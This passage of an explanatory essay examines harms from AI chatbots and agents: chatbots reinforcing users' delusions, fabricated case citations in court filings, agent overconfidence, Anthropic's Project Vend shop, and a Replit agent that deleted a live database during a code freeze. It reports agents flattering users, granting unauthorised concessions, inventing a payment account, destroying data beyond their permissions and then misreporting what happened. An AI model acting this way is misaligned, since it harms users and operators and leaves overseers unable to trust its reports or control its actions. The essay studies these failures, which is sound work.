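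She recovered with antipsychotic medication and went home after a week. Three months later, after she had stopped the medication and slept badly while travelling, she again believed she was communicating with her brother. By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say her delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement the second time.

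The logs from the first episode show a chatbot helping to build her delusion. The same delusion returned in the second episode with little help from a chatbot, which suggests that her illness could produce it without flattery. She had several other risk factors, including depression, a prescribed stimulant, lack of sleep and a lasting tendency towards magical thinking. A neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to have been the only cause.

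*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes the second patient, a man in his thirties in England with no psychiatric history. After taking several recreational drugs at an event, he slept about five hours in total over six nights and talked at length to GPT-4o about what he saw as a spiritual awakening. When he asked whether he had "completed life", the chatbot told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". It also gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan.

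Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his psychosis, and the drugs came first. But the chatbot also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic prescribed in the emergency department, and he cited its advice when he refused. Doctors detained him under mental-health law because of his condition and the risk of accidental harm. His care plan included "no ChatGPT", and he improved over the next two weeks, although he was also sleeping better and taking medication by then.

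A chatbot can do harm without starting an illness, as it did in this case. Someone in a manic episode has already lost some of the judgement that normally helps people discount flattery. If the chatbot argues against treatment, it weakens one of the few remaining checks. After recovering, the patient put the same prompt into another company's model, which suggested he talk to a doctor.

### What lawsuits allege

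OpenAI has faced many such claims. Moore and colleagues note that two advocacy groups filed seven lawsuits in November 2025 alone, with allegations that included delusions and suicide. Everything below is an allegation from a complaint, which gives one side's account and quotes only the parts of a chat history that its lawyers chose.

In July 2026 a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in San Francisco County Superior Court (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, 2026). The suit alleges that ChatGPT lacked safeguards, drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek real-world help (Dunya News, *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness*, 2026).

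Prada (2026), in *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus*, describes what appears to be the same suit. InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of an Ars Technica article, gives a longer timeline. The man had reportedly used ChatGPT since 2023, at first to ask about weight training, food and the stock market. In autumn 2024 he told it about his diagnosis and medication. The following February, during a manic episode, staff removed him from a plane, and he described the incident to ChatGPT. The suit alleges that the chatbot treated it as a spiritual calling rather than a possible sign of illness.

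He came to believe that he was Jesus, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT supported this belief for weeks. At one point he told ChatGPT he was afraid he was deluded. According to this account, it sometimes advised him to get professional help and at other times affirmed the delusion. OpenAI's response could therefore be true without answering the complaint. He survived a suicide attempt and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

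If the dates are right, this man's crisis began about two months before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. Torres also began using his chatbot in early 2025. OpenAI therefore went back to the kind of version that was already in use when the alleged harm began.

Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died by suicide in 2025 (Dupré, *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, 2026). If the headline quotes the chatbot accurately, it raised the possibility that she was delusional and dismissed it. In a third suit, a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health, which led to a crisis (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

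Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Two days earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI separately. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the attorneys general's claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. These accounts describe filings, not findings by a court. If the cases go to trial, they could produce complete chat histories and medical records, which would be better evidence than the complaints.

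Moore and colleagues report that 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025, demanding safeguards to "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs". That wording covers harm from any chatbot's output, whether or not the product is sold for health care or therapy. The broad scope makes sense for delusions, because most of the people in these records were using a general-purpose chatbot.

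### Whether chatbots cause delusions or attract people who have them

The simplest alternative explanation is that people who are becoming ill seek out chatbots. In the support group's reports, companionship was the most common reason for using one. Mental illness can cause loneliness early on, and loneliness can lead people to chatbots, so heavy use may be partly a symptom. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed he was receiving coded messages from online media when doctors diagnosed psychosis. He began spending most evenings alone with an AI only after six weeks of treatment had brought limited improvement.

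Delusions have also drawn on new technology for at least a century. Moore and colleagues mention a classic 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires connected to the bed. The machine did not exist, so it could not have caused their illness. In a modern equivalent, the Vanderbilt records include 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Chatbot use had apparently made the same number of patients worse. Pierre and colleagues add that some of the news coverage could reflect a moral panic.

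However, GPT-4o answered its users, which the influencing machine never did. A person who thinks the television is sending them messages has to imagine those messages. Pierre and colleagues conclude from their patient's logs that the chatbot helped to form her delusions and was not merely their object. The order of events supports this conclusion, because the chatbot's replies changed from discouraging to encouraging over the hours before she went to hospital. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes users drifting towards delusions over days or weeks, often without a single tipping point. A feedback loop would look like this, but mania and psychosis can also develop this way without a chatbot.

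The evidence is better for one half of the loop, in which a long, troubled conversation makes the chatbot's replies worse, because Moore and colleagues controlled the length of the history in *DelusionEval*. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, and delusional replies earlier in the chat did not fully explain the increase.

The other half of the loop, in which the replies make the person worse, is harder to prove because researchers could not ethically assign people with a mental illness to months of flattery. The experiments with healthy people found that biased or approving replies made them more certain that a mistaken rule was correct or that they had been in the right. But a delusion is a different kind of belief, and the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing evidence "cannot establish that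 chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis".

Illness and chatbot use may both contribute to the same delusion. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerability and habits interact with the chatbot's flattery and fabrication. On that view, a particular delusion might not have developed without both. The clinical records fit this account better than the idea that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people. Most of the Vanderbilt patients had a psychiatric history, both patients who shared their transcripts had barely slept, and one had taken drugs.

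Developers have reason to remove flattery even if it is only one cause of a user's delusion. A reply that tells someone they may be at the frontier of human consciousness is harmless to a novelist but dangerous to a man in a manic episode, and the chatbot may be talking to either. The man's vulnerability doesn't excuse the reply, because it increases the damage the reply can do, and the conversation often contains evidence that he is vulnerable.

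Companies could do more to settle the question than outside researchers can. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's model on known dates for millions of people at once. It could check whether signs of delusion in the same users' messages grew more slowly after they switched to a less flattering model, and compare those users with others who still had the old one. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which a user showed warning signs but came to no harm. These cases could be the comparison group that the 19 logs lack.

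### A chatbot built for therapy

Some chatbots help people with mental illness. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built for therapy. American adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder had significant reductions in symptoms after using it, compared with people on a waiting list. This is stronger evidence of cause than anything in the records of harm, because the researchers assigned participants at random.

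The trial compared people using Therabot with people on a waiting list, so it does not show how Therabot compares with a human therapist or with ordinary ChatGPT. Some of the benefit could have come from regular attention or from expecting to get better. The trial also studied conditions other than psychosis, so it is not evidence that Therabot would be safe for someone who believes he is Jesus.

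Moore and colleagues point out that talking about suicidal or violent thoughts can help patients, so a chatbot that acknowledges painful feelings is not necessarily failing. The danger comes when it also endorses the beliefs behind them. A therapist can tell a frightened man that his fear must be exhausting without agreeing that his neighbours are spying on him.

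## Fabricated case law in court

Fabricated case law has left clearer evidence than delusional spirals have. Real cases appear in public records and legal databases, so an invented one is easy to expose, but it is hard to prove that a chatbot made someone's delusion worse. By late November 2026, one researcher had collected 2,334 legal decisions that dealt with material an AI had apparently invented.

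### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended that deadline.

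In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel (2023) described how the lawyers had looked for legal support. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience, but in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from relatives and the press, and thought it was a kind of super search engine.

Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country, then said that bankruptcy did pause the deadline, but cited no cases. Schwartz asked for supporting case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases. In Castel's words, the chatbot "complied by making them up", producing summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist.

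Each of those later requests assumed that supporting cases existed, much as the drug-name test assumed that Tylenol and acetaminophen were different drugs.

Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks after he filed it, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had also written, and LoDuca submitted them under oath.

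The excerpts included judges' names and docket numbers but made little sense. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* started as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. A different decision cited itself as precedent.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two leading legal databases. His first sworn statement suggested that this answer had misled him. In a second, he said he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. If so, the answer came too late to affect either filing. Castel held the changing story against him.

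The reply confidently repeated an earlier fabrication. It wasn't flattery in the strict sense, because Schwartz had not said he believed the case was real.

Schwartz had tried a better check before at least one of the two filings. He looked for the full text of *Varghese* himself and found nothing. The empty search was evidence that the case did not exist, but he trusted the chatbot more and, as he told the judge, supposed that the case was unpublished or hard to get.

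In June 2023 Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He ordered them and their firm to jointly pay $5,000 and to send letters to Mata and to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

### What the count includes

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, including some in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. It excludes mere accusations by an opponent. Some entries record only a warning or an order to explain, rather than a punishment.

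The total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), published on 23 November, gives the latest figure, 2,334.

The number of new cases has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

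Some of that fall will probably disappear as older decisions come to light. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 944 decisions from before 2026, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. The last two weeks of the year can't plausibly account for all 254 others, so many must have been added late. The counts for recent quarters will presumably grow in the same way, especially the current one.

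The database also understates how often people file fabricated material. For a case to appear in it, somebody has to notice the fabrication, a judge has to write about it, and Charlotin has to hear of the decision. He told NPR in July 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025). He told Robert more recently that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Both remarks can be true, since courts handle an enormous number of cases.

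Nobody knows how many court filings involve AI, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of documented cases. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or about 1 in 42,000. But most of those 40 million cases probably never included a legal argument written with AI. Nobody has measured how many did, or what share of fabrications courts catch. If 1 in 100 cases included such an argument, the rate would be 1 in 420. If courts also caught only a tenth of the fabrications, it would be 1 in 42, a thousand times the original figure.

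### Who gets caught

Most of the people caught in the United States had no lawyer. Vaquill, a legal-data company, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. About 20 more involved others, including expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed a hundred suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by October, and people without lawyers account for most of the errors there too.

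Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, published by Stanford, covers 114 US cases up to October 2025 and the 129 firms and public offices involved. Half of these firms and offices were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The AI errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defence in 31%.

Small firms like Schwartz's may make more of these mistakes because they have fewer people to check drafts and less money for legal databases. They may also be more likely to get caught. A large firm can find an invented case before filing the brief, so the error is never counted. A lone lawyer suing a company often faces a bigger legal team with time to look up every citation. Pfefferkorn's figures can't separate these explanations, and they don't include how much AI-assisted work firms of each size produce.

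Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named the software used, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Vaquill found that ChatGPT was still the most commonly named tool a year later, but roughly 30 to 40 entries named a product sold specifically to lawyers. Social Science Space (2026) also found Grammarly in the database, so a lawyer who only wanted proofreading help might end up with a false citation.

### When the consequences are severe

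Courts have punished the worst offenders far more heavily than Castel did. The largest US sum in Vaquill's count of cases involving lawyers is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The fake cases had been cut from a filing, but the legal claims they supported stayed in, and the court called this a coverup.

The typical penalty hasn't risen. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers had a dollar figure, and the median was $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's state bar association, counted monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 US cases (19%) from 2025 and 58 of 668 (9%) from the first seven months of 2026, though some of the later cases may still end in a penalty.

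Judges also disagree about how severely to punish lawyers who cite fabricated cases. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which a majority of the judges only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge thought sanctions appropriate. In a study of such incidents, Feldman found that serious consequences were much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations or blamed others, and less common when they promptly admitted the error. Candour may not explain the whole difference, because lawyers with worse errors may also have more reason to hide them.

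In three decisions from the spring of 2026, fabricated case law affected a murder case, a binding award and a prisoner's appeal, with consequences that can't be measured in fines.

Hannah Payne is serving life plus 13 years in Georgia for murder and other crimes. When she asked for a new trial, prosecutor Deborah Leslie used AI to draft the briefs against her and a proposed order for the judge to sign. The judge refused a new trial in September 2025, in an order that was largely Leslie's work. According to the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the order contained at least nine citations to cases that either did not exist or did not support the points they were cited for.

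When the justices asked about the order in March 2026, Leslie said she didn't believe those citations had been in her draft. Nine days later she admitted she had used AI without checking the results, and identified twelve more bad citations. She also withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

The court vacated the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had written. It suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months and urged trial judges to read proposed orders carefully. Two justices dissented, but only from the criticism of the district attorney's office. The court has not yet ruled on Payne's arguments for a new trial.

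In a Quebec dispute, the arbitrator himself relied on AI. In August 2025, he ruled for a health authority against a clinic, upholding a contract that set a deadline much shorter than the province's usual three years. The clinic's lawyers then looked up his sources. Gluckstein recounts that three citations led to completely different judgments and were the only authorities behind the arbitrator's legal reasoning.

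The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. Sookman (2026) explains that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide, and the invented citations were the evidence that software had decided instead. According to the Commercial Litigation Blog, the judge held that a legal error would not have been enough to annul the award, even on a matter of public policy. If the AI had supported the same conclusion with real but irrelevant cases, the award might well have survived.

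The third case involved a tool made for lawyers. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug trafficking and was appealing his sentence with a court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026) reports that Howe used Westlaw's CoCounsel to prepare two briefs containing quotations found in no legal authority. Earlier tests had found that such tools hallucinate even though they search real documents.

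Howe said he had never used CoCounsel in this way for an appeal, according to EDRM's *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?*. The court removed him and refused to pay him for the appeal. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) deals only with Howe's conduct and leaves Farris's sentence undecided, so Farris had to wait for an answer because of his lawyer's mistake.

### Why courts notice

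Anyone can look up a legal citation to check whether the case exists. The opposing side has a good reason to check, because a fake case discredits the whole brief, while few other chatbot users have an opponent who gains by proving the chatbot wrong. Judges then describe the problem publicly, so researchers can count the incidents.

| Case | How far the fabrication got | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
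| *Mata v. Avianca* | A brief | The airline's lawyers, within two weeks |
| *LeTennier*, a New York appeal | 23 fake citations in appeal papers | Opposing lawyers |
| Quebec arbitration | A binding award | The losing side's lawyers |
| *Payne v. State* | A signed order in a murder case | The state's highest court, six months later |

The New York lawyer in the second row argued that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court was not persuaded. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* adds that many of the fake citations came after someone had alerted the lawyer to the problem.

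In *Payne*, the trial judge signed the order without catching the fakes, and they remained in it until the case reached the Supreme Court. Checking citations also takes time that many courts don't have. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a federal judge in Texas who wrote that one of the country's busiest courts had "scant resources" for it. Some courts now also criticise lawyers who did not make the errors themselves, according to an ABA Journal article that Currier quotes.

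Even a careful search catches only the crudest failure, a citation to a case that doesn't exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free software from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones. It can flag a case it cannot find, but somebody still has to read the real cases to learn whether they support the argument. Hicks also describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes made mistakes that look like ordinary legal writing, such as giving up points their client didn't need to concede or relying on decisions that courts had set aside.

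The errors that courts find are changing. In February, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A fall in the number of invented cases could therefore mean that filings are getting better, or that the remaining errors are harder to see. Charlotin's database includes misrepresented cases as well as invented ones, but only those that a court has noticed.

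### Where nobody is checking

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit. The chatbot says he can and cites a case that doesn't exist. She believes it and gives up. The landlord doesn't look up the case, because he has no reason to correct a mistake that saves him money. A fabrication that would embarrass a lawyer in court has cost her the deposit, and because no judge hears about it, it will never appear in any database.

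People acting on private legal advice often sign contracts, accept settlements or decide not to sue without anyone testing the law behind the decision. In the expected-harm formula, the chance that someone catches the error, $c$, could then be close to zero even though the amount at stake is the same as it would be in court.

Professional work outside court gets less scrutiny than a legal brief. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) covers a published report from one of the world's largest accounting firms. The article also relays GPTZero's warning about invented citations. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has a commercial reason to look for such citations, and most reports have no reader with a similar incentive.

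Medicine's many checks are poorly suited to catching this failure. A pharmacist can catch a dangerous dose on a prescription, but will never see the chatbot answer that persuaded someone to stay at home. If that person gets worse, the illness is an obvious explanation, so nobody may think to ask about the chatbot. Doctors' records can go wrong too. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted notes often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom. Such an omission is harder to catch than an invented case because it leaves no citation for someone to look up.

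The legal field is good at finding fabrications, so the thousands of court decisions about them do not show that chatbots are worse at law than at medicine. Other fields may have a similar problem but no comparable record of it.

### Whether the fault is the lawyer's

One objection is that careless lawyers, not chatbots, are to blame for these filings. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, and looking up a case takes minutes. Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

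This is right about responsibility, but a court deciding whom to punish isn't deciding everything that caused the error. LoDuca was careless when he signed a brief without reading any of the cases in it. If Schwartz had found those cases in an ordinary legal database, LoDuca would have been just as careless, but the cases would have existed. If either lawyer had acted on what a simple search showed, ChatGPT's invented cases would not have reached the court. The harm required both ChatGPT's fabrication and the lawyers' carelessness, and reducing either would have helped.

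The objection also does little to help the people who bear the loss. Farris didn't choose his lawyer's software, and Payne had no say in how a prosecutor drafted an order against her. People without lawyers do choose the tool, but usually because they can't afford anything better, and they may not know that a convincing citation can be fake. Pfefferkorn holds lawyers ultimately responsible, but argues that companies must not oversell their tools or hide their flaws.

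After *Mata*, the software developer Simon Willison expected the publicity to protect other professionals from the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, he called that expectation naive (Willison, 2025). In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem had grown despite news stories, training courses and pleas from judges.

Rapid growth in AI use worked against the warnings. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 said they used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier. If use grows faster than care, the number of errors rises even as the average user becomes more careful. Training courses for lawyers also don't reach people who represent themselves.

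Many of the warnings were about ChatGPT, but the problem has also appeared with other tools. Howe was using a product from a trusted legal publisher. In England, a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently after an ordinary internet search returned an AI-written answer, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Someone who avoids chatbots can still copy a fabrication from search results.

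If Charlotin is right that better models and tools explain most of the fall in new cases during 2026, that is evidence that earlier models and tools helped cause the problem, since a lawyer's duty to check citations was the same in 2026 as in 2023.

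## Agents that act on their own answers

In *Mata v. Avianca*, opposing lawyers caught ChatGPT's invented cases before they could affect a ruling. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task using tools such as a web browser or a command line, possibly with nobody checking its work between steps. If it mistakes a live database for a spare copy, it can delete the database a second later.

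In the expected-harm formula, the chance that someone acts on a wrong answer, $a$, is close to 1 when the model acts on its own answers. The chance of catching the error, $c$, depends on the checks the operator has built. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. An agent may also take hundreds of steps before a person looks at its work, whereas a chatbot normally stops after each reply.

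### How small errors add up

An agent also builds on its earlier mistakes. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, describe how one early error, such as choosing the wrong tool, can "poison" everything that follows and leave the agent highly confident in a completely wrong result. Tools add more errors when they fail or return bad data. A problem may not become visible until long after the step that caused it.

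Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right, and nothing catches a mistake. If the steps are independent and all of them matter, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

or about 36%. A chatbot with the same reliability would answer 49 out of 50 separate questions correctly, and its one wrong answer would leave the other 49 intact. The agent fails at nearly two tasks in three. To finish 90% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

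Real agents often do better than this, because they can notice that a command has failed and try again. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult tasks, which leaves more of the easy ones free of mistakes. But an agent can still judge each step well and misjudge the whole task. In the calculation above, an agent that is rightly 98% sure of its last step should be only 36% sure that the task has succeeded. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument with a model of a chain of subgoals, in which confidence at the last step tends to be too high for the whole task.

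### Agents that expect to succeed

An operator could manage an unreliable agent fairly well if the agent could predict when it was likely to fail. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this ability on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes 107 lines of code across four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and at several points a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success.

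| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Before any work began, Gemini's estimates of the chance of success averaged 99%. The estimates fell as the work went on, but they fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop did little to distinguish the two. When the estimating agent saw a finished solution, its confidence was high again. In one task, an agent that had seen only the problem gave a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. An agent that saw the finished code found it convincing and gave 82%, but the code failed.

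The models' estimates were too high, and they barely separated good work from bad, so they would give an operator little help in choosing what to review first. When a successful solution was paired with a failed one, GPT's estimates after the work ranked the successful one higher about 58% of the time, Claude's 55% and Gemini's 51%. Chance would give 50%. Asking several models didn't help much either. In 87% of cases, all three made the same prediction before the work began about whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

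Telling the estimating agent to look for bugs before giving a number helped most. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Across the models, the share of failed solutions that received an estimate of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. In one case, an agent doing an ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success, but the fix failed. An agent told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information.

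The bug hunt cost $0.52 per solution instead of $0.23 and did little for GPT, because it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by nearly the same amount. A simple statistical rescaling of GPT's ordinary estimates did far better, with an error of 0.01. However, an operator needs a record of how similar tasks turned out to do this. For Claude and Gemini, the bug hunt seemed to lower the estimates more for bad solutions, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

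Kaddour and colleagues did not let the estimating agents run the code, which is the first thing a programmer would do. The tasks were also hard, which may explain some of the overconfidence. An agent that gave every task a 75% chance of success would be well calibrated on tasks it completed three-quarters of the time, but overconfident on harder ones. The overconfident models in the medical tests did something similar. It is therefore plausible that agents carry over their overconfidence from answering questions, though the researchers did not investigate where it came from.

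### Training an agent to expect failure

Companies can train this kind of overconfidence down, at least in small models. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, worked with a 7-billion-parameter model playing ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With every action, the agent stated its confidence $c$ that it would eventually complete the chore. Once the attempt was over, the training gave each of those statements a score of

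$$1-(c-Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent with a 20% chance of success gets its best average score, 0.84, by saying 20%. If it says 90%, it averages 0.35.

Unlike training on human approval, this rewards the agent for an accurate forecast whether or not anyone likes the forecast.

Over all steps, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the method. The agent still completed about a fifth of its tasks, so the improvement did not reduce its performance. An agent that Hathidara trained only to state its confidence in the right format did not improve, which is good evidence that the scoring caused the improvement.

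Hathidara points out that much of that drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A program that always gave the same low number could have a tiny calibration error and still be no help in deciding which tasks to hand to a person. A more useful result is that, among the first few steps of each attempt, the 10% with the highest confidence led to success 56–66% of the time, compared with 49% before training.

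The agent had become better at recognising tasks it would fail, but not at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In a second text game, it could tell them apart to some extent early on. A live test in a simulated online shop was inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues reduced calibration error with a separate statistical model that uses signs of uncertainty from the whole course of a task. On one very hard set of questions, the error fell from 0.66 to 0.03, but here too the ability to distinguish successes from failures improved only slightly.

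These results suggest that overconfidence in agents is partly fixable, and that a low calibration error does not by itself justify leaving an agent unsupervised. A rule that stops an agent when its confidence falls below a threshold is useful only if that confidence varies with the quality of the agent's work.

### The shopkeeper that gave discounts

Project Vend is the clearest case of a chatbot losing money by being agreeable. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

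Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop run by an AI agent. Customers talked the agent into offering discount codes, and then into lowering prices for people who hadn't used them. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent began its reply with "You make an excellent point!" It announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days. Its sharpest loss came from buying many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

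Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. Claude's wording in the shop supports this, since Claude models in the medical tests also praised a user's "excellent" point before abandoning a diagnosis. Granting discounts is recognisably the same habit, though it falls outside the narrow definition of sycophancy because a discount is not agreement with a false belief. In a shop, each concession also costs the business money.

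Other mistakes had nothing to do with pleasing people. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans sell online for $15, and ordering them would have pleased the customer, but the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to send their payments to an account it had invented, an ordinary chatbot fabrication that in this case could have misdirected real money.

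Anthropic then moved to newer Claude models and gave the agent, Claudius, better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's account of this second phase, *Project Vend* (2025). The company also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that the two shared many blind spots.

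Both agents also welcomed an employee's proposal to set a price in advance for onions in January, which Seymour Cash called "Brilliant!" They dropped the plan only after another employee pointed out that an obscure US law from 1958 bans such contracts. Their mistake seems to have come from both a readiness to agree and ignorance of the law.

Procedures worked better than the AI boss. Anthropic prompted Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its quotes higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both more realistic. A person still had to check every purchase. It is hard to say how much each change helped, because Anthropic made several at once and its staff gradually tired of haggling. The customers had also been trying to trick the agent for fun, so it might have lost less money with ordinary shoppers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office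 launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs for its users. On 18 July he posted on X, as quoted by The Stack, that the agent had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed two days later that the agent had deleted live data. He called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

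The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the change and that the data was gone for good. According to the software engineer Vanlightly, Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. Replit's instructions described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin also accused the agent of making up reports and user data to hide what had happened (SFist, 2025).

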